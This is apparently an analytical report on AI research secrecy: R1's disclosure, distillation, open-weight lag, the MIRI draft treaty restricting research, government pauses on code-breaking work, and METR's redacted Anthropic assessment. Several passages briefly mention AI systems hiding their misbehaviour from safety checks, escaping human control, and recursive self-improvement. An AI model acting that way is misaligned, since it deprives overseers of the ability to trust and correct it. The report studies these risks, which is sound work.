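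A researcher might also argue that somebody else would have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument by asking researchers to consider what decision they would like the whole field to make. By this standard, DeepSeek can't excuse itself by pointing to QwQ, and Christiano's claim that others would soon have built RLHF doesn't justify publishing it. The rule prevents developers from using each other as an excuse, but it exaggerates what one developer can achieve by staying silent, because in practice the others don't follow.

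Attackers must also be able to absorb and apply what they read. Plenty of people noticed R1, which tied for first place in a public vote on chatbots within a week of its release. The paper alone isn't enough to build such a model, since the reader also needs the base model and the chips, but the weights are nearly enough. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether defensive knowledge can serve an attack, or the reverse. R1's visible reasoning can serve both purposes, since it helps safety researchers study the model and helps others copy it.

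They conclude that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. A scientific insight helps strong researchers just short of the frontier, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who can't afford the training. DeepSeek released both the paper and the weights, and therefore reached a wide range of people.

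For defenders, the first factor on the list is again what they would have had without the release. Safety researchers outside the leading companies could not examine o1's raw reasoning, and few could have trained a comparable model. R1 gave them one they could study in detail. It added less as a warning, because o1 had already shown what such models could do, though R1 did show how fast others could follow. Another factor is whether the release drew more people to defensive work. University researchers can certainly use this kind of material, and most of the s1 team worked at universities, but s1 made a model more capable, so it doesn't show that the release had this effect.

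The remaining factors are whether an effective defence exists and how easily it spreads. Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as moderate and report that adding a risk control system makes it much better. Those controls protect only people who use R1 through a service that has them. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the controls out, and DeepSeek can't update downloaded copies. Nobody has a reliable defence against a model that escapes human control.

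Shevlane and Dafoe blame much of the confusion over GPT-2 on people who borrowed arguments from computer security, where a quick fix usually exists. Misuse of AI tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice, and nobody can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software fixes have also become less reassuring as a precedent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which the model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000.

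On these factors, the weights favoured attackers more than the paper did, because using them takes the least skill and they can't be corrected after release. The weights were also what outside safety researchers most needed, so the balance depends on how dangerous the model is. Shevlane and Dafoe hold that greater potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure in either direction, and R1's weights will do little harm compared with those of a much stronger model. The method will stay important because developers can apply it to every later base model. The framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as faster science and cheaper services, so it isn't enough on its own to judge whether DeepSeek should have published.

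### Secrecy and distillation since R1

Companies have become more secretive, mainly for commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 statement in which Google said it generally wanted to share its research after checking how people might abuse it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months. Whittlestone and Ovadya had worried that laboratories would use the danger of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves, but Google DeepMind's reasons were apparently commercial. A rule made to protect a product can still slow the spread of dangerous methods, but it will also hold back safety findings that embarrass the company, and the company will drop it when publishing becomes more profitable.

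The dispute over distillation has become diplomatic. In September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Its report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes companies that build software to automate distillation. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of chips because they pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and can train on it as often as they like. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It can't reproduce everything a leading model does.

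An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The latest Chinese models offer some evidence for the second view. The commentator She Zongming (2026) recalls in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese developers released no flagship model for about three months after July 2026, while Anthropic was strengthening its defences against distillation, and that many people took this as proof that they depended on it. In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on an index of general ability, compared with 58 for the leading model, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot had already credited the previous version to its own innovations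 in model design. The company has an interest in making that claim, and it could have collected American output before the defences were strengthened, but one strong model refutes the idea that Chinese progress would stop without fresh distillation.

Some of the borrowing is hard to avoid. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages in DeepSeek's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they deny adding any on purpose. Methods and models also pass from Chinese labs to American ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open-weight models.

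### How many months secrecy buys

R1 appeared four months after OpenAI announced o1 in September, and about one month after the December version whose mathematics scores it matched. Four months is the better measure of the delay, because competitors could start work when o1 was announced. Later estimates measure how long ago a closed model reached the level of the best open-weight models.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
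|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Estimates by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and Epoch AI suggest that a lead in general ability over the best open-weight competitor lasts three or four months. The longer lag in *How far behind are open models?* is the more trustworthy figure for real ability, because it comes from tests whose questions aren't public, so developers can't have trained on them, even by accident. Secrecy and the other factors that keep a leader ahead therefore seem to produce a combined lead of three to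 ten months.

Secrecy accounts for only part of the lag. A leader also has more money, more chips and more experienced staff, so it would stay ahead for a while even if it published everything. The table shows that other factors matter, since Amazon and Moonshot finished their models almost three months apart even though the same secrets were kept from both.

The lag also changes quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 nearly ten months behind the closed models. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which was built on the same base model and matched o1 in mathematics. A new method can let a follower catch up suddenly, because the leader has had little time to build on it. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test, and tests go out of date as models master them. SemiAnalysis therefore compares models era by era, using the tests that people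 relied on at the time. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, as the evaluation group METR believes they are at Anthropic, a lag of four months covers more progress now than in 2024.

In one respect, the figures understate what secrecy can do, because they start from the day a company announces a model or puts it on sale. OpenAI must have known for some time before September 2024 that its method worked, and during that time competitors had no announcement to react to. A company could extend that period by keeping such a model for its own use, and nobody outside could measure how long it lasted.

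## Restricting AI research by treaty or government request, 2025 to 2026

A company that keeps a training method secret can later change its mind, and its competitors have made no promise to keep similar methods secret. Some people who fear a rogue AI therefore want governments to forbid the most dangerous research everywhere. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by members of MIRI's governance team with a commentary on each article. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign.

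### Why limit research as well as chips

Most of the draft deals with computing power. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a threshold slightly below what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need none. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. A developer with 16 H100s would need a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

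These limits work only if the same amount of computation keeps producing roughly the same ability. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without telling anybody. At the 16× to 60× a year that the MIRI Technical Governance Team estimated a month later, the 4.2 years would shrink to between 13 and 20 months.

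Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. They also worry that a sudden jump in efficiency would give inspectors no time to adjust. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. A different approach to AI might need very few chips from the start.

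The 3× figure probably overstates what researchers would achieve under the treaty, because it comes from years when they could test their ideas on ever larger clusters. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable innovations help mainly at large scale, so a limit on chips would slow research. But it would do much less to slow research on methods that work well on small machines, which are the ones that would undermine the treaty.

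Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They cite the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, a single publication that they think started the boom in language models. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call research into more efficient algorithms "a lethal poison for humanity" and propose making it illegal to publish new ones. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some might share results secretly, but they guess that a ban would deter about 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. They would leave the rest, who would have far less money, to the police and intelligence agencies.

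They offer no evidence for the 99.9%. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, so the remaining 0.1% would be about 70 people. Without salaries or large clusters, those 70 could hardly build a frontier model the way companies do now, but they might be able to develop a new approach that needs little equipment.

### What the draft forbids

Article VIII of the draft lists the restricted research. The book's website has its own, stricter text in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*.

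| Kind of research | November 2025 draft | Version on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods for general-purpose AI | Restricted if they significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed | Restricted if they improve a frontier model's capability or efficiency at all |
| Training spread over many sites | Restricted if it would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities | Restricted, along with training designed for consumer hardware |
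| Approaches other than machine learning | Restricted if they materially advance towards superintelligence | Restricted |
| Better AI chips and ways to make them | Restricted | Restricted |
| Single applications, such as medical diagnosis | Permitted and encouraged | Not mentioned |

"Restricted" research is either controlled or prohibited. Scientists may continue controlled research, but their government must monitor it and show it to an international office, the Research Controls division. Governments must prevent prohibited research, and they promise not to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or help anyone else do so. Conjecture let its staff work on secret projects and restricted only whom they told, whereas this clause bans some research outright.

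The Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, would decide which research belongs at which level and answer scientists' questions. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the treaty organisation could move the boundary at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. The head could therefore close a French or Brazilian laboratory's field overnight, and the laboratory's government would have no vote on whether to reopen it.

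Nobody has yet clearly defined which research should be restricted. In an online discussion, a reader summed up the clause as creating a committee to decide what counts as research towards general AI and ban it. The reader feared that the committee would face heavy pressure to restrict less, and suggested clearer tests, such as requiring researchers to name the specific task they want to solve, or banning any system that works well when others copy it into a different field. One of the drafters replied that they lacked good answers on the details. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which the team presented the following summer, lists 28 ways to check compliance but leaves open which research to restrict.

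The transformer shows how hard this is. Its inventors introduced it as a better way to do machine translation, which looks like a single application. A committee applying the November draft in 2017 might well have encouraged the work. The test of copying a system into another field would have flagged the transformer, but only after people had read about it and tried it in other fields.

### One safety project under the treaty

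Suppose nobody had invented RLHF, and a team of alignment researchers proposed it under the treaty. They want to train a model like GPT-3 on human preferences, as Ouyang and colleagues did in 2022.

The limits on computing power would not stop the project. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and the main InstructGPT runs took about 6 × 10^21, less than 2% as many. Sixteen H100s could do the InstructGPT runs in under five days, and that amount of computation is below the level at which inspectors get involved. Only Article VIII therefore determines whether the project may go ahead.

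The team asks the Research Controls division for a ruling. RLHF is a new way to train general-purpose AI, so the exemption for applications doesn't apply. The division must judge whether it would "significantly increase model capabilities" or dramatically cut the computation needed. InstructGPT's lower scores on several standard tests suggest that RLHF doesn't significantly increase capabilities. But people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, and a cautious official could call that a dramatic saving in computation. Under the website's version, RLHF would clearly be restricted, because it makes models more useful for the computation spent on them.

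If the division classed RLHF as controlled, the team could continue under supervision. If the division prohibited it, the team would have to stop, and no member state could fund, teach or publish the work. The draft lets the treaty organisation exempt "safety evaluations" from the limits on training, but RLHF changes a model, while an evaluation only tests one. The draft has no general exemption for alignment research. Even after a favourable ruling, the team could not try RLHF in a run of more than 10^22 operations until the organisation added it to a list of approved techniques.

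Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until alignment research has succeeded for years, so they need this kind of work to continue. A general exemption for safety would be easy to abuse, since almost any company could describe a better training method as a way to make its model follow instructions. An office that can read each proposal in confidence might do better than a fixed rule, but it would still have to predict a method's differential effect, which nobody can measure reliably. It would not need to consider the method's commercial value. Critics of RLHF complained mainly that ChatGPT attracted investment to AI, but under the treaty that money could not pay for larger training runs.

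### Checking on researchers

Scher and colleagues think governments can check compliance because few people are critical to building frontier models. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably hundreds are critical. Under their proposal, each state would create an agency that keeps in touch with researchers, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries through a secure channel. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get asylum, and confidentiality agreements would not bind them.

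If an inspector found an unfamiliar method in the code for one of the larger permitted training runs, that would be further evidence of restricted research, because those runs may use only approved techniques.

The two leading states would be the hardest to check. A challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, requires consensus in the Executive Council. While the council has only two members, each can block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to fill this gap. Barnett adds that a state unwilling to open its military data centres may also refuse access to classified research programmes, and that even a state without such a programme has to convince others of this.

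Scher and colleagues concede that research needing little equipment is another weak point. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They would also reduce the temptation to break the rules by paying people who lose their work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

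Interviews and employment records are of little use when AI does the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough to advance superintelligence much through their own work. According to a report by the American think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 stating that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. They wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this research through international coordination. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can do the work. Governments would then have to monitor what existing models do as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid monitoring existing models because it is more invasive.

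### States outside the treaty

If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The treaty therefore denies AI chips and the machines that make them to states that don't sign. If a state or company still tries to build superintelligence, members can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. The treaty lists breaking the research clauses as one of the grounds for such action, if there is credible evidence that the aim is superintelligence.

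*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that militarised international bodies enforcing a complete research ban would put the world on "a permanent wartime footing". The November draft is narrower than a complete ban, and it requires any use of force to be proportionate and to end once the threat has gone. But the objection still has weight, because strikes could enforce the limits on chips much better than the limits on research. Destroying a data centre would not stop people from remembering a method they had read about.

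Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and centralise chips. They reply that the present course is worse, because the first company to build an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This will persuade readers who think superintelligence is near. Readers who doubt that would be accepting a definite loss of liberty to prevent one that they consider speculative.

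Their reply also does not address who would hold the secrets. Governments would send the treaty organisation details of controlled research and accidental discoveries, and developers would show it their training code. The organisation would then have to pass everything it received to the United States and China, so that each could check compliance for itself. One collection would hold the world's most hazardous AI methods, and the two governments best able to use them could read it. The draft has rules to protect confidential information, but these mainly guard against outsiders. A council member that left the treaty would have to give up its large chip clusters but would keep the information it had received.

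### Free speech and export controls

US courts might strike down a ban on publishing AI research. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear secrecy law of 1946 as their main precedent, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether it is constitutional when applied to private work. The government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled. The MIRI Technical Governance Team examined the risk of First Amendment lawsuits in a separate paper two months before the draft.

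On academic freedom, Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend it as the only way to stop progress, and hope that it would do negligible damage outside AI. They point to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. However, the biologists gave up only some experiments and could publish the rest of their work, whereas many AI researchers would lose their whole field.

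Export controls are a milder tool, which the United States already has. Under its "deemed export" rule, a company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the country. The government also treated encryption software as a munition until 1996. Under a 1951 law, it can bar patent applicants from disclosing or even using their inventions, and it has issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography.

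Export controls are easier to enforce on chips than on ideas. American export rules generally exempt information that is already public, since nobody can stop foreigners from reading it. In the 1990s, the rules also treated a printed book differently from the same text on a disk. In 1997, supporters of the encryption program PGP took its source code abroad as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. An AI company can likewise put a method beyond these controls by publishing it. The controls can therefore help a company that already wants to keep a method secret, but they do not stop an American developer from using the method carelessly at home.

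Governments can more easily restrict access to a finished model that runs on its developer's own computers. In June 2026 the Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its new Mythos and Fable models or face licensing restrictions, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), citing Axios. Officials cited an unspecified threat to national security, although Anthropic had reportedly completed testing with the government before the release.

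More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to relent. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they complained that the action had "taken the best models away from defenders", who use them to find and fix flaws. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the action set a precedent against using American models for defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The executives had a commercial interest in the models, but their complaint is plausible because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. The order also did not restrict knowledge of how to build such models.

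### The request to pause code-breaking research

Six months later, a dispute arose over the companies' unpublished research. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

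The next day VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

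The companies have confirmed the discoveries and the secrecy about methods, but they didn't mention a pause in their statement. VandeHei names no source for the request and writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. Nobody has reported which experiments stopped, or for how long. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both accounts could be true, since VandeHei attributes the request to the administration and the NSA may not regard a pause in one kind of research as slowing AI.

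If the report is right, the government tried to restrict a kind of knowledge that is much easier to contain than methods for building AI. Only a few companies had models good enough to find the weaknesses, so officials could contact them all privately. The secret also only has to last until people replace the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three to ten months, so a pause might last roughly as long as the two companies need, though many other organisations will take longer. Anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could still read them later.

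Defenders don't need the secret either. A bank can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack on the old ones works. But an alignment researcher has no safe standard to switch to, and usually has to know how developers train a new kind of model in order to make it safe.

Secrecy has limits even in this favourable case. By announcing that the weaknesses exist, the companies told capable mathematicians that there was something to find, which is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies also can't easily separate code-breaking from the rest of their work, because a model that gets better at mathematics will probably get better at breaking codes too. They are therefore adding safeguards to stop their models from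 helping anyone develop new attacks, but someone who builds a comparable open-weight model can leave those safeguards out.

The NSA has a conflict of interest as well. It protects American communications but reads foreign ones, so it could gain from weaknesses that nobody else is studying. VandeHei approves of its caution, but reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". Under the MIRI draft, the rules would at least be public, and any member state could challenge how others apply them. A company that receives a confidential request has no published rule to appeal to, and outsiders can't tell whether the government wants to protect the public or keep an advantage.

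## METR's redacted report on Anthropic, 2026

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, it concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had persuaded METR, because the evidence could help other developers speed up too. A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they told the public about weaknesses in internet cryptography but withheld the methods.

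### Why automated AI research worries people

AI researchers come up with ideas, write code to test them, run experiments and interpret the results. AI systems already do some of this work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says this trend could lead to what it calls recursive self-improvement, where a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it hasn't reached this point and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

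The worry is that better AI would find better training methods, which would produce still better AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that a company could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, day and night. Experiments would still need chips, which might slow the process considerably.

Faster research isn't dangerous if safety work speeds up equally, but Chan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it will. A capability usually has a score that an automated researcher can try to raise, whereas a system that hides its misbehaviour can make safety look better than it is. Governments and other institutions may not speed up at all. A company that needs fewer human researchers also has fewer people who understand its systems in detail, and a handful of them might decide alone what to build. But AI systems that do research leave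 extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would never accept.

People who make the exfohazard argument care most about the order of discoveries. They think learning to control AI will take longer than making it more capable, and automating AI research would widen that gap if it mainly sped up capability work. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists skill at AI development among nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, along with skills such as deception and cyberattack.

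### What METR saw and concluded

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use within the company. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

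Anthropic also supplied scores for models it hadn't released, and the dates when most employees could start using them. METR didn't ask to try these models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The internal scores make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

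METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it can't publish | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× wouldn't surprise it |
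| The index, main analysis | 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8× |
| The index, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| The index, including other developers' models | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it is less informative than it looks. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4×. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025. All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right.

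METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the shares simply add up, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help and twice its old speed with it. METR thinks other factors were important in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause.

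In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, and the figure is easy to reconcile with a much smaller gain overall. If AI makes one part of the work *k* times faster and leaves a fraction *f* unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

With *k* = 12, the overall speed only doubles if 45% of the original time went to things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

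The published evidence makes it likely that Anthropic has sped up, but it isn't enough to tell whether the factor is closer to 1.4 or 2. Most of METR's team settled on 2 after seeing unpublished material.

### What Anthropic removed

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and tell readers whether its findings depended on that material.

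METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader who doubts the factor of two can see which parts of the argument are missing. The table doesn't show how strong the missing evidence was, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

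The items differ in how useful they would be to a competitor:

| Evidence | Possible use to another developer | Possible use to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Deciding how much to invest in better methods | Checking that better methods, rather than more chips, explain the speed-up |
| Details of bottlenecks | Learning which problems to work on first | Judging whether the acceleration will continue |
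| Forecasts for future models | Setting targets and timing products | Preparing before the models exist |
| Key intermediate measures | Comparing its own training with Anthropic's | Testing the estimate without relying on finished models |

METR's analysis of bottlenecks is the clearest case of an exfohazard, and removing it also did the most damage to the report. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Governments would most need to check this finding, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

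A visible gap can also draw attention, as the sentence missing from the Smyth Report did. METR's headings are too general to reveal much, since every frontier developer already knows that it has bottlenecks. Without the headings, a reader might assume that the published benchmark scores were METR's only evidence.

Anthropic had not previously redacted METR's findings on this scale. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

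### Two versions of the August report

Part of what Anthropic kept private in the summer has since come out. In August 2026 it published a risk report covering February to July, which rated the risk from automated research as low. A security blogger's post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) that Anthropic had publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

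METR read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

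The small difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic had written the number 2 into its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the relevant threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public report could conclude that the company was safely below this level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

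Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently" cross it. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

The August wording is hard to defend as protection against an exfohazard. A competitor couldn't learn how to train anything from a single ratio, and Anthropic let METR publish the figure three months later. The omission also had little obvious commercial value, since a company about to sell shares might well want investors to know that its research was speeding up. Anthropic may simply have preferred a cautious statement to a precise one. As a result, the public read a less alarming account than Anthropic's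 staff did.

### The case for withholding the evidence

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

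The second reason is the usual exfohazard argument, applied to evidence about a danger. To show convincingly that AI is speeding up research, METR would have to describe where it helps, how much, and what still holds it back. Another developer could use the same description as a list of priorities, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. The developer wouldn't need Anthropic's code, because knowing which efforts had worked would save it from trying the rest.

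Shevlane and colleagues warned about this in 2023. They wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to outsiders, but they recognised that published results can draw attention to a dangerous ability and that the test tasks may help others train it. The problem is especially serious for research skill because nearly every AI company wants a model that can improve its next one, while few would knowingly train a model to build weapons.

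The redactions also made it easier for Anthropic to give METR access to forecasts for a future model and internal measures of several stages of training. A company that expected all of this to be published would probably have shown METR much less. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if Anthropic wouldn't have allowed the report otherwise.

### The case against

METR says readers of its report have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outside checks would be useful even if METR's experienced staff were careful, because they disagreed about the estimate and the withheld evidence was open to several interpretations. Critics could test Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress because the data were public, but they can't test the most important parts of METR's assessment.

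Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used its models. When METR (2026) reviewed the report in May, it found that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR hadn't judged whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Readers who see only a company's conclusion won't notice when the evidence for it is poor, even if the conclusion is right.

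The company's motives are also hard to assess. "Information that could accelerate other AI developers" could describe a trade secret as well as an exfohazard. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was preparing for what might become the largest share offering in history. Both of McCandlish's reasons may be sincere, but either would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which one prevailed. They had the same difficulty with the employee's earlier account of Anthropic's review of its own publications.

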